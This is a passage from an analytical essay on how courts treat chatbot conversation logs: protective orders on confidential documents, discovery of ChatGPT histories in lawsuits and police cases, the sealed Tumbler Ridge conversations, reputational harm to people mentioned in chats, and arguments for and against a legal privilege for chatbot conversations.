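Courts have been stricter when people put someone else's information into a chatbot. A protective order restricts what each side may do with confidential documents it receives in a case. In *Morgan*, these could include medical, financial and personnel information, and V2X said it had interviewed or taken statements from more than 30 witnesses. Braswell prohibited both sides from putting such documents into an AI service unless a contract barred the provider from training on them, barred it from disclosing them except where necessary to run the service, and required it to delete them on request. She acknowledged that this ruled out most cheap chatbots and put people without lawyers at a disadvantage.

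Giving an AI agent access to confidential files can break a protective order even if nobody pastes them into a chat. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission under a protective order* (Robinson, 2026) describes a trademark case in which Alan Tillman, who had no lawyer, gave OpenAI's Codex access to files that included Airbnb's confidential documents. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive, but he conceded that the program had reviewed an expert report. On December 2, 2026, Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that he had broken the protective order, which required him to first certify certain safeguards in writing.

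Unlike chatbot settings, such orders protect people mentioned in the documents. A witness whose medical details appear there is protected even without knowing that a chatbot is involved, because the other side has a reason to object. This protection applies only within a lawsuit, and only to documents that one side has marked as confidential.

### How often private conversations reach court

The Washington Post searched public records and local news in August 2026 and found 12 court cases from the past two years that cited chatbot logs. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes the newspaper's explanation that the true number is hard to know because police and lawyers do not have to present everything they collect. Such a count might also miss demands that a judge refuses, as in *Warner*. Twelve is therefore a minimum for public cases and is of little use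 for estimating an individual user's chances.

R.K.C., a teenager, sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over social media addiction and mental health problems. Defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). In one conversation, he had asked what his father meant by saying that he would get a million-dollar settlement and asking what would make him happy if that did not. R.K.C. settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against Meta. Mike Morgan, a partner at the law firm Morgan & Morgan, said the messages had not affected the outcome.

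In another case, OpenAI told the FBI that a user in Florida had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. The company's software flags conversations that may involve dangerous behaviour, and staff can contact the police if they find an imminent and credible risk to others. Local police identified the ex-girlfriend and found that the user, Darren Zhou, had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation.

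Police often don't need the provider's help because they can read chats on a person's phone. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the Post that most people consent when officers ask to look through their phones, although they can generally insist on a warrant. Officers can't find a chat by scrolling through the phone if it was deleted from the account before the search, so deletion is more useful here than for keeping chats out of training data. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier but still a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

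### Twenty million logs in the copyright suits

News organisations and other plaintiffs suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted to see how people used ChatGPT. On January 5, 2026, a federal court in New York upheld orders for OpenAI to produce 20 million user logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI holds tens of billions of logs, so the sample is at most about one in a thousand. These users were not parties to the suits, and nobody suspected them of anything.

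OpenAI had to de-identify the logs, which makes it harder to connect a conversation with an account. But the re-identification experiments showed that the text itself can still identify someone. Whether these logs expose anyone depends on how much identifying detail remains and how closely the plaintiffs' teams read them.

In *Heppner*, Rakoff quoted the ruling, in which the court had reasoned that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations that they "voluntarily disclosed" to OpenAI and that the company keeps in the normal course of business. This argument is weakest for people mentioned in the conversations. The nurse may have chosen to give OpenAI her colleague's email, but the patient with HIV disclosed his diagnosis only to the people treating him.

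### The Tumbler Ridge conversations

In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI. The company had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and she had opened another. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted the court to keep her conversations sealed.

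On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations be released on December 8, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She found that OpenAI had given no specific, compelling reason to outweigh the public's right of access, and that the press had already published many of the exchanges. She allowed the parties to hold back advice on making weapons and explosives. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because the suits partly concern how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

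OpenAI's privacy arguments failed mainly for lack of support. The company cited British Columbia's privacy law, but Corley called the reference vague and noted that no person or body in the province had claimed a privacy interest. OpenAI also failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. A provider could still make a stronger argument in another case.

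The lack of objections is weak evidence that nobody's privacy is at stake. Van Rootselaar is dead, so she cannot object, and a classmate or relative she described to ChatGPT might not know that she did. If OpenAI had identified passages about other people, it could have asked for narrow redactions, which would have been more persuasive than asking to seal everything.

### Harm to reputations and relationships

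Court records meet several conditions for reputational harm that accidental leaks often do not: they can connect the words to a person, readers have a reason to believe them, and an opposing lawyer has an incentive to search years of conversation for the most damaging line. In one message in the Post's review, a user asked whether Yahoo could still retrieve an email deleted a year earlier. Millions of people might ask that innocently, but it looks suspicious in a lawsuit about missing evidence.

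Even so, none of these cases clearly shows that a chat damaged someone's reputation. An indictment for a $150 million fraud would have hurt Heppner's reputation whatever he had typed, and he was later convicted (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, 2026). Zhou's conversations contributed to his arrest, but he had also sent the threats. People judge Van Rootselaar by the killings. A better test would be an ordinary divorce or employment case in which the chat log revealed something embarrassing that had little to do with the dispute.

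R.K.C.'s case comes closest to showing relationship harm. The court used his initials, but people who know the family could probably recognise him and his father, whose private remark about money has now appeared in national news. Some readers may conclude that the father cared more about the settlement than his son did, though the son was asking about the remark because he did not understand it. The case proves that a person mentioned in a chat can lose the confidentiality of a family conversation, which Citron and Solove count as the first part of relationship harm. There is no report that the two fell out over it, so the case does not prove the later loss of trust.

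Disclosure probably benefited Zhou's former girlfriend, because it helped the police find and warn her, or at least investigate the man threatening her. People mentioned in a conversation therefore do not always want it to stay private. Zhang and colleagues' codebook does not cover this possibility, and its entry for legal topics describes a leak of confidential information, not a court order or a report to the police.

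### Whether chatbot conversations should have their own privilege

Altman has argued that conversations with chatbots should receive legal protection similar to that for conversations between clients and lawyers. The best argument for this is that people use chatbots for the same purposes as they use lawyers and therapists. Someone who describes a trauma to ChatGPT because they can't afford therapy doesn't get the confidentiality a therapist would provide. Several of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed already assumed that the law protected them, and some might stop asking for help if they learned otherwise. Society has long accepted losing some evidence so that people can speak freely to lawyers.

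Ira Robbins makes the opposing case in *Against an AI Privilege*, which Rakoff quoted. He argues that recognised privileges depend on a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and faces discipline for breaking them. No such relationship exists with Claude. Legislators could partly meet this objection by imposing duties of confidentiality on providers in return for a privilege, but providers would then have to give up some of their present freedom to reuse and disclose what people type.

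A privilege would also hide evidence that courts need. Zhou's messages supported the case that his threats were credible, and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs need the logs to show what ChatGPT told a troubled teenager. OpenAI would benefit if such records stayed secret, which is a reason to be careful about its chief executive's proposal. Exceptions for threats and for claims against the provider would cover both cases.

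The breadth of a chatbot privilege is a harder problem. A therapist's privilege covers only therapy, but people also use ChatGPT to write code, plan holidays and occasionally prepare crimes. Protecting all of these conversations would go well beyond the privilege between lawyer and client. A privilege limited to requests for legal, medical or psychological help seems easier to justify, although judges would have to sort conversations that mix such requests with other uses, as the nurse's request about a shift did.

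Even a good privilege would protect less than users might hope. Patti kept Warner's ChatGPT use private, but the same order required her to sign releases for records held by two therapists and a doctor. A privilege modelled on attorney-client privilege would belong to the user, so R.K.C. could have invoked it to keep his father's remark out of the case, or waived it, without asking his father.
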